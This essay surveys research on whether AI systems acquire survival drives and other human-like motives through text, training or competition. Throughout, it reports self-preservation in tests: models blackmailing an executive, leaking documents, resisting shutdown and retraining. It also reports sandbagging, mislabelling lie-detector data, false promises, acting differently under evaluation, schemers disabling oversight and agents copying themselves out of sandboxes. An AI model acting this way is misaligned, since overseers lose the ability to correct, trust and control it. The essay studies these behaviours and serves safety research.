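Post-training looks more like an upbringing, since it consists largely of examples, approval and correction. The Kelloggs thought that praise, explanation and companionship had changed Gua far more than the house and its furniture. But praise worked on Gua because she already hated to be out of favour. A language model does not need to want approval for post-training to work, because the training changes its connections directly. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that human social motives depend on rewards built into the brain, which upbringing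 alone would not supply.)

Heylighen would presumably keep language models at the bottom right however they were trained. But as in the Swampman case, that placement would not tell us how they behave.

Like the comparisons between species, the studies of children and apes cannot settle what training alone could do to a system designed from scratch, because every individual in them already had evolved drives. Gua's limitations are weak evidence that training cannot give a machine human motives, because her upbringing had to work on a chimpanzee's brain, whereas developers can adjust every connection in an artificial network. Her successes are equally weak evidence that training can, because the household seems mostly to have given her new ways of getting what she already wanted.

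An AI without a childhood would not necessarily resemble the neglected children in the Bucharest study. A neglected child needs someone to be attached to and has nobody. A machine without that need would not become withdrawn for lack of a caregiver, and giving it a caregiver would not by itself create the need.

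## Whether language models acquire human motives from human text

If a language model picks up some human motives as well as vocabulary from human writing, then an AI can acquire human-like motivation without evolving or growing up.

### From predicting text to playing a character

Imagine a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A language model in pretraining will predict the next words more accurately if something inside it keeps track of what David wants and how people treat rivals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave a story like this to a model that had gone through pretraining only, and in its continuation David gave Linda a lukewarm reference. (Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

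The texts used in pretraining include speeches, novels, arguments on web forums and stories about robots. According to Marks and colleagues, the model learns from these texts to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. To turn the model into an assistant, developers give it text laid out as a conversation between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training then makes helpful and accurate lines more likely.

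The persona selection model is the theory that post-training selects and refines a character the language model can already simulate, rather than creating a new kind of mind. Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant's character. If the Assistant in an example patiently corrects a mistake, the model shifts towards characters who would do that and away from characters who would sneer. Marks and colleagues attribute goals and beliefs to the Assistant, but not necessarily to the network that simulates it, just as people discuss what Hamlet wants without attributing desires to a printed copy of the play.

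LeCun and Pinker expect an AI to lack human-like motives unless somebody builds them in, but the persona theory implies the opposite. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, states that "human-like behavior appears to be the default" and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. If an AI assistant became dangerous, Marks and colleagues would expect a familiar cause, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

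### Evidence for the persona theory

Some of the evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver goods to a customer in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These could be just habits of speech, like the food grunt that Donald Kellogg learned from a chimpanzee. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse at the same time. Training for good performance would be unlikely to reward that. Marks and colleagues think such emotional language appears because the model predicts how a person in the Assistant's position would react.

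The models also draw on fictional machines. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a line of reasoning about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips. This is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged it.

Better evidence is that narrow training can change a model's whole character. Models trained to write code with security holes then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. According to the persona theory, somebody who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When researchers used much the same code but changed the user's requests to ask for security holes, the broader change did not occur, presumably because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of bad character.

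Researchers have also looked inside the networks for patterns of activity that represent particular concepts. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one such pattern strongly controlled the malicious behaviour that followed bad training. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another team found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters and places it close to helpful human professionals. This pattern existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is.

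Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has aims of its own and is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask that it might take off. In one of their experiments, post-training also affected what the model wrote when continuing a user's message. In the message, the user promised to flip a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it tends to avoid. The model made the coin favour the preferred task 88% of the time and the other task 1% of the time. Before post-training, it had usually treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. Marks and colleagues can explain this either as the Assistant's preferences leaking into other text or as the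 network's own preferences.

The theory is also hard to refute. If an assistant makes a mistake that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, defenders of the theory can reply that the network was simulating a sensible person, but not well enough to avoid the mistake. And goal-directed behaviour does not always depend on imitating people. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, without training on human games.

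### Changing what models read about AI

Researchers can test the theory more directly by changing the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, far fewer than leading models have. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on a version with most of the discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

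The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two actions an AI could take. One action was acceptable, and the other was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers would want, for example by avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. The artificial documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

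| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI greatly reduced how often the model chose misaligned actions, even in situations the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Removing most discussion of AI also lowered the rate of misaligned choices, but adding more bad examples raised it only from 45% to 51%, and not at all in situations the documents did not cover. Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so these two rates may reflect guessing as much as any tendency towards misconduct.

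Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to remove. They did only one training run for each condition. The models also only chose between written options, so the experiment does not show how an agent would act.

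The experiment also concerns how models learn to play AI characters, which is not quite the same as how they acquire human motives. To test whether models acquire those motives from human text, researchers would have to remove writing about ambition, jealousy and the fear of death from the training data. This would be much harder than removing writing about robots, because those subjects appear in so much of what people write.

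### Tests of shutdown and replacement

Self-preservation is the human-like motive that researchers have tested most in AI agents. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and read that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless ways of objecting.

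In one version, the model also had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of these runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. With neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

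In a separate scenario, the models had a conflicting goal but were guaranteed that they would not be replaced. All 16 leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival, at rates from 4% to 100%. The threat of replacement alone was therefore enough to make some models misbehave, but models could also misbehave without it. Anthropic was unsure how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

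In a less dramatic test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad, who is sceptical of arguments for AI catastrophe, notes that the test used a single task in which resisting did no real harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model.

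Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why models resist shutdown. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of runs, though the researchers counted a run as a failure if the model first tried to save its answers. Compliance rose to 84% when they told the model in advance to accept shutdown, and to 100% when they made clear that this took priority over the maths task. It stayed at 100% when they added that they would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it. The model also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the task. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did.

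A commenter on their post objected that this misses the point, because a model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its work is treating survival as an instrumental goal, as many people who worry about AI have always predicted. The commenter thought explicit instructions had merely outweighed that reasoning. The objection is fair, but it implies that the test provides no evidence of a human-like desire to live.

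Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for inconsistency by asking them whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same figures twice, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the proposed replacement. Thirteen models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of cases. Rates across all 23 models ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. Biased models invented switching costs when playing the existing system and dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

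Migliarini and colleagues call this score the self-preservation rate, but a model gets a high score only if it also favours the proposed replacement when assigned that role, and the replacement has no position to preserve. A model that favoured whichever role it was given would score highly. The test seems to measure loyalty to an assigned role more than any wish to survive.

The broadest test, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), put 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept retraining or report its own fault. Agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the runs that showed self-preservation, the person did not get the outcome they needed. Agents resisted most often when they had to give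 up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of those runs.

The overall figure includes some fairly innocent behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which might have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues also count any resistance as self-preservation, whatever the reason. Their comparisons between similar scenarios are better evidence about motives.

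In one comparison, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. In another, agents labelled examples that would be used to train a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive examples in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7% when it would monitor another AI or a human employee.

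Other comparisons are evidence against self-interest. When a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of runs. When the memory contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent resisted in 54%. Agents opposed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

### Imitation, the task or a lasting drive

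A model that resists shutdown may be imitating a character who would fight to survive. It may be trying to finish its assigned task. Or it may have a lasting drive to keep operating, whatever its task and whichever character it is playing. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the test | Imitation | Assigned task | Lasting drive | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Depends on the character | No resistance | Resistance continues | No resistance in three models |
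| The threat moves from the agent to another system | Less resistance if the character is selfish | No change | Less resistance | Less mislabelling in the lie-detector test |
| Training adds stories about admirable AI | Large fall | Little change | Little change, unless the stories weaken the drive | Large fall in blackmail |
| The model plays a different character | Resistance varies | Little change | Little change | Misconduct varied with the AI's name |

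The last two results come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigates why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in Anthropic's tests. Most of the models' safety training had used ordinary chat, without the tools that agents use. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model facing an unfamiliar situation treated it as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI character in one. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

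Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about admirable AI. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is the closest thing to a replication of Tice and colleagues' result. Anthropic trained an already pretrained model on its documents, which is a different method, but it tested behaviour in a more realistic setting than a choice between two written options.

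They also compared ways of teaching good conduct. Training on thousands of examples in which the Assistant simply resisted similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Including more ethical reasoning in the examples lowered the rate to about 3%. The persona theory can explain the difference, since a person's reasons reveal more about their character than a single good act does. But good training might also restrain a drive, so these results favour imitation without ruling out the alternative.

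Pursuit of the task explains the maths tests well but the knowledge test less convincingly, because an agent that gives wrong answers on purpose is sabotaging its immediate task. The agent might still have been protecting a larger assignment that it expected to continue. The different results for the clinic's notes and the lie detector suggest that no single explanation covers every case.

Behaviour that begins as imitation can also become a lasting drive. A child who copies her father's fear of dogs may become permanently afraid of them. A language model could likewise begin by imitating characters who fear death and end up resisting shutdown in every situation. Calling that resistance a drive is a prediction about how persistent it will be, which is a separate question from whether it began as imitation.

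An experiment could test whether models resist shutdown because they imitate characters in their training text or because they are trying to finish a task. Researchers would train several copies of a model that differed only in whether the characters in their training text accepted shutdown or fought it. They would then ask each copy to shut down, varying whether its work was finished, whether the scenario was dramatic and which character it was playing. Resistance that disappeared when the character changed would be evidence of imitation, while resistance that occurred only when work was unfinished would be evidence that the model was trying to finish its task. If a copy kept resisting through all these changes, it would have something like a drive. Researchers could run the same test on agents trained only from rewards in simulated worlds to find out whether such a drive requires human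 writing.

Models often recognise when they are being tested, which complicates the evidence. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. In the SurvAIval scenarios, however, telling agents that they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. A model may be playing whatever role the scenario seems to suggest, such as a villain when the scenario is full of threats and secrets.

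### Whether it matters that the motive is imitated

Heylighen finds it reassuring that language models absorb human values from text, because he thinks a system that has learned what matters to people is unlikely to turn everyone into paperclips in pursuit of some arbitrary goal. He sees the real task as making sure that models apply the ethical values they have learned, though he still regards these values as only acquired preferences.

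Boudry argues that an AI that seems to deceive people, like one that professes undying love, only appears to have a motive. He adds that if nobody asks these systems for anything, "they'll just sit there impassively".

The test results give the sceptics considerable support. None of these experiments has shown a drive that operates regardless of the task. Changes in wording can make resistance disappear, and rates of resistance vary widely even between models from the same company. Developers have also reduced these rates. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests in which Claude 4 had misbehaved, though they do not claim this guarantees safety.

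But Boudry's comparison with love works less well for an agent that can act. A chatbot's declaration of love may change nothing outside the conversation, while a blackmail email can reach its victim. Zhang and colleagues make this reply, drawing on the researcher Murray Shanahan's earlier description of chatbots as playing roles. They argue that an agent that only plays a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm through its tools. In their tests, what the agent said was often harmless. In 35% of self-preservation cases, it promised to take the step the person needed and then never took it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face likewise did damage whether or not the agents had motives of their own.

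The reply that an imitated motive can do as much harm as a genuine one is strongest for single acts, such as a threat. A takeover would probably require many agents to pursue the same aim for a long time, so the risk of catastrophe depends more on whether a motive lasts than on whether it is genuine. A character that a model imitates may vanish when the conversation ends, unless developers give the agent a lasting memory or train the same character into every copy.

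Human text also contains sympathy and loyalty, so a model that can learn ambition from it can learn those too. This might make AI safer, as Heylighen hopes, but kind motives can also lead to disobedience. The agents that refused to delete the clinic's notes seem to have been protecting patients. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to protect other AI models. One possible explanation in the article is that they had learned a human instinct to protect loved ones, or even strangers. A faulty system could be as hard to shut down when another model protects it out of loyalty as when it resists out of selfishness.

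Defenders of the argument from history can reply that all these motives still come from evolution, because evolved people wrote the text. That may well be true, and it would support the claim that human-like motivation requires a social and evolutionary history somewhere in its past. But language models would then have that history indirectly, through the text, so it would not follow that AI systems will lack such motivation. The original argument is stronger for an AI that learns without human writing. Language models may also become more like such an AI as developers rely more on rewards. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like the characters in their training text, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

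## Whether AI training and competition act as natural selection

According to premise 3, AI systems have been shaped by neither natural selection nor life in society. Language models get something of both from human writing, but the premise could also fail more directly if AI systems were acquiring a selective history of their own. Developers make many versions of a model and keep those that perform well, and customers adopt some products and drop others. If this counts as natural selection, the process that gave animals their survival drives may already be shaping AI.

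### Variation, inheritance and differential reproduction

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction).

Suppose companies use 100 AI agents, of which 20 are hard to switch off. If the companies make three copies of each of those 20 and two copies of each of the others, 60 of the 220 agents in the next generation, or 27%, will be hard to switch off. If the companies instead dislike the trait and make only one copy of each agent that has it, the share will fall to 11%.

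An equation devised by George Price puts this in general form. When copying is exact, the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait (1 for an agent that is hard to switch off, 0 for any other), w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with the trait leave more copies than the rest. When the agents that are hard to switch off leave three copies each, the covariance is 0.16. Dividing by the average of 2.2 copies gives about 0.07, which is the rise in their share from 20% to 27%.

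Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold whether or not AI companies like the trait. Meeting them shows that selection is happening, but which traits spread depends on whether they covary positively or negatively with fitness. Most of the dispute about AI is about the direction of that relationship.

| Process | Variation | Inheritance | Differential reproduction | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
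| Training one model | Different outputs and internal patterns | Connection strengths carry over from one update to the next | Rewarded patterns gain influence, but nothing has offspring | The developers' rewards |
| Competition between models | Models differ in ability and conduct | New models reuse older code, data and methods, including rivals' | Successful models get more users and imitators | Customers, developers and regulators |
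| Software that copies itself | Little, unless the copies change | Copies keep the original's code | Copies that escape deletion spread | Whatever lets a copy persist |

Competition between models meets the conditions for natural selection fairly easily, but training meets them only loosely because developers adjust a single network. Biologists usually assume that natural selection requires reproduction, although *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that it does not.

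### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will select for AI traits that people should fear. He imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year without trouble, the company simply asks it for a new campaign. Later the company gives its AI agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In this scenario, firms that keep such decisions in human hands lose business to those that delegate them.

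If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options. It will sometimes make more money, and competitors will copy it. Self-preservation could spread in a similar way. A company is more likely to remove an agent that is easy to remove than one that has become essential to its daily work, whether or not either agent wants to survive.

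Hendrycks expects the forces that made people cooperative to do little to make AI systems cooperate with people. Even selfish people depend on others, but advanced AI systems might eventually not need people at all. In Tomasello's account, hominins came to care about their partners because they needed them, so AI systems that didn't need people would lack this reason to care about them. AI could also change much faster than any animal, because developers, or the systems themselves, can copy and edit software in minutes.

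Hendrycks compares three generations of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and played better, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. The comparison suggests that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is much weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish systems, since a program can be both opaque and obedient.

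Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusually wide sense, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. A bee that dies defending its hive counts as selfish in this sense because its relatives carry much of the same information. An AI that takes over somebody's job often counts too, and by the same standard so does the steam drill that replaced railway workers. Hendrycks accepts that selfishness in this sense does not always involve self-preservation or power-seeking, so the spread of "selfish" AI would not by itself refute LeCun and Pinker, who deny that AI will have drives to survive and dominate.

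### Boudry and Friederich's reply

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to draw conclusions that hold only when no one is doing the selecting. Wolves and greyhounds were both shaped by selection, but people chose which greyhounds would breed.

They make this difference more precise with a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes tend to have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Clear cases of Darwinian populations score highly on most of these dimensions. Cells multiplying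 inside an animal's body are a marginal case, because differences in their survival do not reflect differences in fitness.

AI development differs from typical natural selection in three ways. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a model has no clear line of descent. They can redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Most importantly, people direct the process by choosing which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of results more important. A breeder who kept only the gentlest animals would get gentle animals even if the changes were random.

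Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated species, which biologists usually define by human control of reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most choose their own mates. A dog that attacks people is likely to be killed or kept from breeding, so aggression towards humans lowers its fitness. AI companies similarly try to remove models that seem deceptive or domineering. But they do not equate "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

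### The farm foxes

Dmitry Belyaev's experiment in breeding silver foxes for docility is the best-known test of how quickly selection can change temperament. Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut began it in Siberia in 1959 with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Trut described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month, from the age of one month until six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. In later years, the researchers let only 4–5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect inheritance.

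By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. These "elite" pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70–80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations. The researchers bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and its foxes snarled and lunged at visitors.

Belyaev's experiment began with farm-bred foxes, however, not wild ones. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), by Kathryn Lord and colleagues, traces them to fur farms in eastern Canada. Breeders there had been raising foxes since the late nineteenth century, and some were already friendly or had white patches. The paper mainly disputes the claim that tameness brings floppy ears, spotted coats and other bodily changes with it. The foxes' history on fur farms does not explain why they became tamer during the experiment.

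The experiment gives Boudry and Friederich good support on one point, since the same selection procedure produced friendly foxes in one line and hostile foxes in the other, depending on what the breeders wanted. The head start also has a parallel in AI. If the persona theory is right, developers who train an assistant are choosing among characters, many of them helpful, that the language model already learned from human writing. Developers who made such a model docile would learn little about how easily they could tame a system that began without those characters.

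Belyaev also had an easier job than an AI company because he selected only for tameness and could reject a clever fox that bit. A company wants its models to be both obedient and capable, so it may be reluctant to discard a very capable model that occasionally disobeys.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a position between Hendrycks and his critics in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

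Tierra is a digital ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them. Tierra ran in a sealed environment, but Müller and colleagues think AI research is moving towards open ones. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Over time the agents get better at modifying agents.

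In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. An agent can leave descendants only by doing well on them. He is right that this is still breeding, since people decide what counts as success. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine a language model proposes the changes, which removes one of the two kinds of human direction that he and Friederich had described.

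Boudry's essay also quotes and answers several objections from the PNAS paper. One is that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. Anyone can download an open model, change it and pass it on. Its developer may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may prefer versions that keep people scrolling. Boudry answers that dogs and crops never had a central breeder either. Thousands of people with different tastes produced them, and he argues that such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish traits. He regards platforms and criminals as breeders with bad aims.

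That answer separates human selection from selection in the wild too sharply. Charles Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich discuss, recognised an intermediate kind, which he called unconscious selection. Farmers who keep their best animals change the breed even if they don't plan to. Suppose that people keep using whichever companion chatbot they would miss most. Their choices would create the selection pressure, as Boudry insists, but would favour chatbots that foster dependence. Those chatbots would be hard to withdraw, although no customer had asked for that.

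Another objection is that breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them harder to keep in a field, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues think will narrow the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This example shows that skill does not bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent that writes software and understands security could get around its restrictions if it had some reason to. Greater ability therefore makes any unwanted goal more dangerous, but it doesn't explain where the goal would come from.

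### When a system passes the test

A condensed version of Boudry's essay appeared in PNAS as a commentary in July 2026. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) responds that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 independent trials has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. But at a million uses a day, the system would fail dangerously about ten times daily.

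Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already conceded that such breeding sometimes fails, as when a new potato variety turns out to be poisonous.

Unlike dogs and potatoes, an AI can learn to recognise a test. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people much less often when it concluded that its situation was not real. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes their evaluations, they may get a model that behaves well everywhere or one that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests that something like this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because training that resembled the evaluations may have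 increased the model's awareness of being evaluated.

Boudry and Friederich anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a selfish AI might well hide its selfishness from its breeders, but that assuming so is circular, because the argument was supposed to explain how the AI became selfish. They are right about deliberate concealment, but a system can behave differently under test without any plan to deceive. For example, a dog may learn to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home, because nobody scolds it at other times.

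Under Price's equation, selection neither removes nor promotes a trait that never affects behaviour during testing, because the trait has no covariance with whether developers keep the model. Testing would favour a dangerous trait only if the trait helped a model pass, as skill at detecting tests does. Blind spots in testing can therefore let a survival drive persist, but something else has to produce it.

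The rest of the exchange consists mostly of policy arguments that don't bear on whether AI is undergoing natural selection. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should act before scientists are certain. Boudry replies that regulation also causes harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for premature deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution, and the ban on Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, for cases of stunted growth and blindness.

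### Reinforcement learning as selection within one system

Rewards could give a model an unwanted goal during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reinforcement learning as selection among "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a network that influence its behaviour. Suppose a robot's network contains a pattern that makes the robot reach for any rubbish it sees. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the connections that produce the pattern, and the pattern gains influence over later behaviour. Patterns that lead to poorly rewarded actions lose influence.

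Very different motives can do equally well under this kind of selection. Consider a coding agent that earns reward when its programs pass automatic tests and please an automatic grader. *The behavioral selection model* describes several kinds of agent that could get top marks:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or wants its own patterns to keep their influence.
- A schemer has some unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and scores well so that developers will release it and give it more power.
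- An agent with a "kludge" of motives has many narrow tendencies, such as passing tests and flattering graders, which happen to add up to a high score.

The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that these agents could behave identically in training but very differently afterwards. The schemer might try to disable human oversight once it had the chance, while the kludge might do nothing very unusual.

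Natural selection gave animals a collection of narrow drives, such as an antelope's thirst and fear, rather than a general desire for descendants. If reinforcement learning works similarly, it should mostly produce narrow tendencies that earned reward, and only some of these would resemble survival drives. *The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect a more general desire for reward as training becomes more varied. Narrow tendencies fail in unfamiliar situations, but an agent that wanted reward and understood how to get it could still succeed, so training would strengthen that desire more often than any narrow tendency.

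Present training does not select that thoroughly. Reward can strengthen only what a model tries, and many models probably finish training without discovering forms of cheating that would have earned more reward. Their behaviour therefore stays closer to what they learned from human text. Developers also test a trained model before release, which adds a round of selection more like breeding. They might offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward may accept and reveal its motive, while a schemer that wants to be released has a reason to refuse. Such tests should screen out many models with bad motives, but if a competent schemer arose, they could favour it over less competent rivals.

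AI training differs from natural selection in several ways. The patterns in a network have no offspring. Training calculates which way to adjust each connection to increase reward, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, observes that machine learning selects among parameters, designs and training procedures, and that whole systems do not struggle to survive. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls human evolution a bad analogy for how training gives AI its capabilities, and looks instead at what an animal learns during its life.

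These differences matter more for which motives to expect than for whether rewards can create them. In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures on animals and language models. An animal that fails at a task in the wild may die, but a language model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" does not. Karpathy thinks this is one reason language models can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. He thinks "commercial evolution" shaped their character more than biological evolution did, with less pressure to keep a tribe alive in the jungle and more to solve the problem or "get the upvote".

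On this account, a desire for approval is the human-like motive that AI would be most likely to acquire from its own history. Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about survival drives but largely agree that AI is under pressure to flatter people. Hendrycks warns that rewards from human raters encourage AI to tell people what they want to hear, and Boudry thinks the pressure on companies to produce helpful systems has made those systems sycophantic. A model that flatters people may not want their approval in any lasting way. If it does, commercial selection will have produced a social motive in a system that had no childhood and no ancestors who lived in groups.

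### What would make AI wild

People still decide which major AI systems to train, release and withdraw, so AI systems today meet the conditions for natural selection mainly in the way domesticated animals do. Boudry and Friederich say AI systems would "go feral" if they began reproducing without human control and competing to persist. They agree with Hendrycks that selection could then favour resistance to being switched off.

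AI systems already have some of the abilities a feral population would need. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. This is evidence of reproduction, but a feral population would also need copies that differed, passed on their differences and went on competing. One of Boudry's readers argued that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had already erased the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The agents did escape their sandbox, but the reader's account doesn't describe descendants that inherited and passed on changes.

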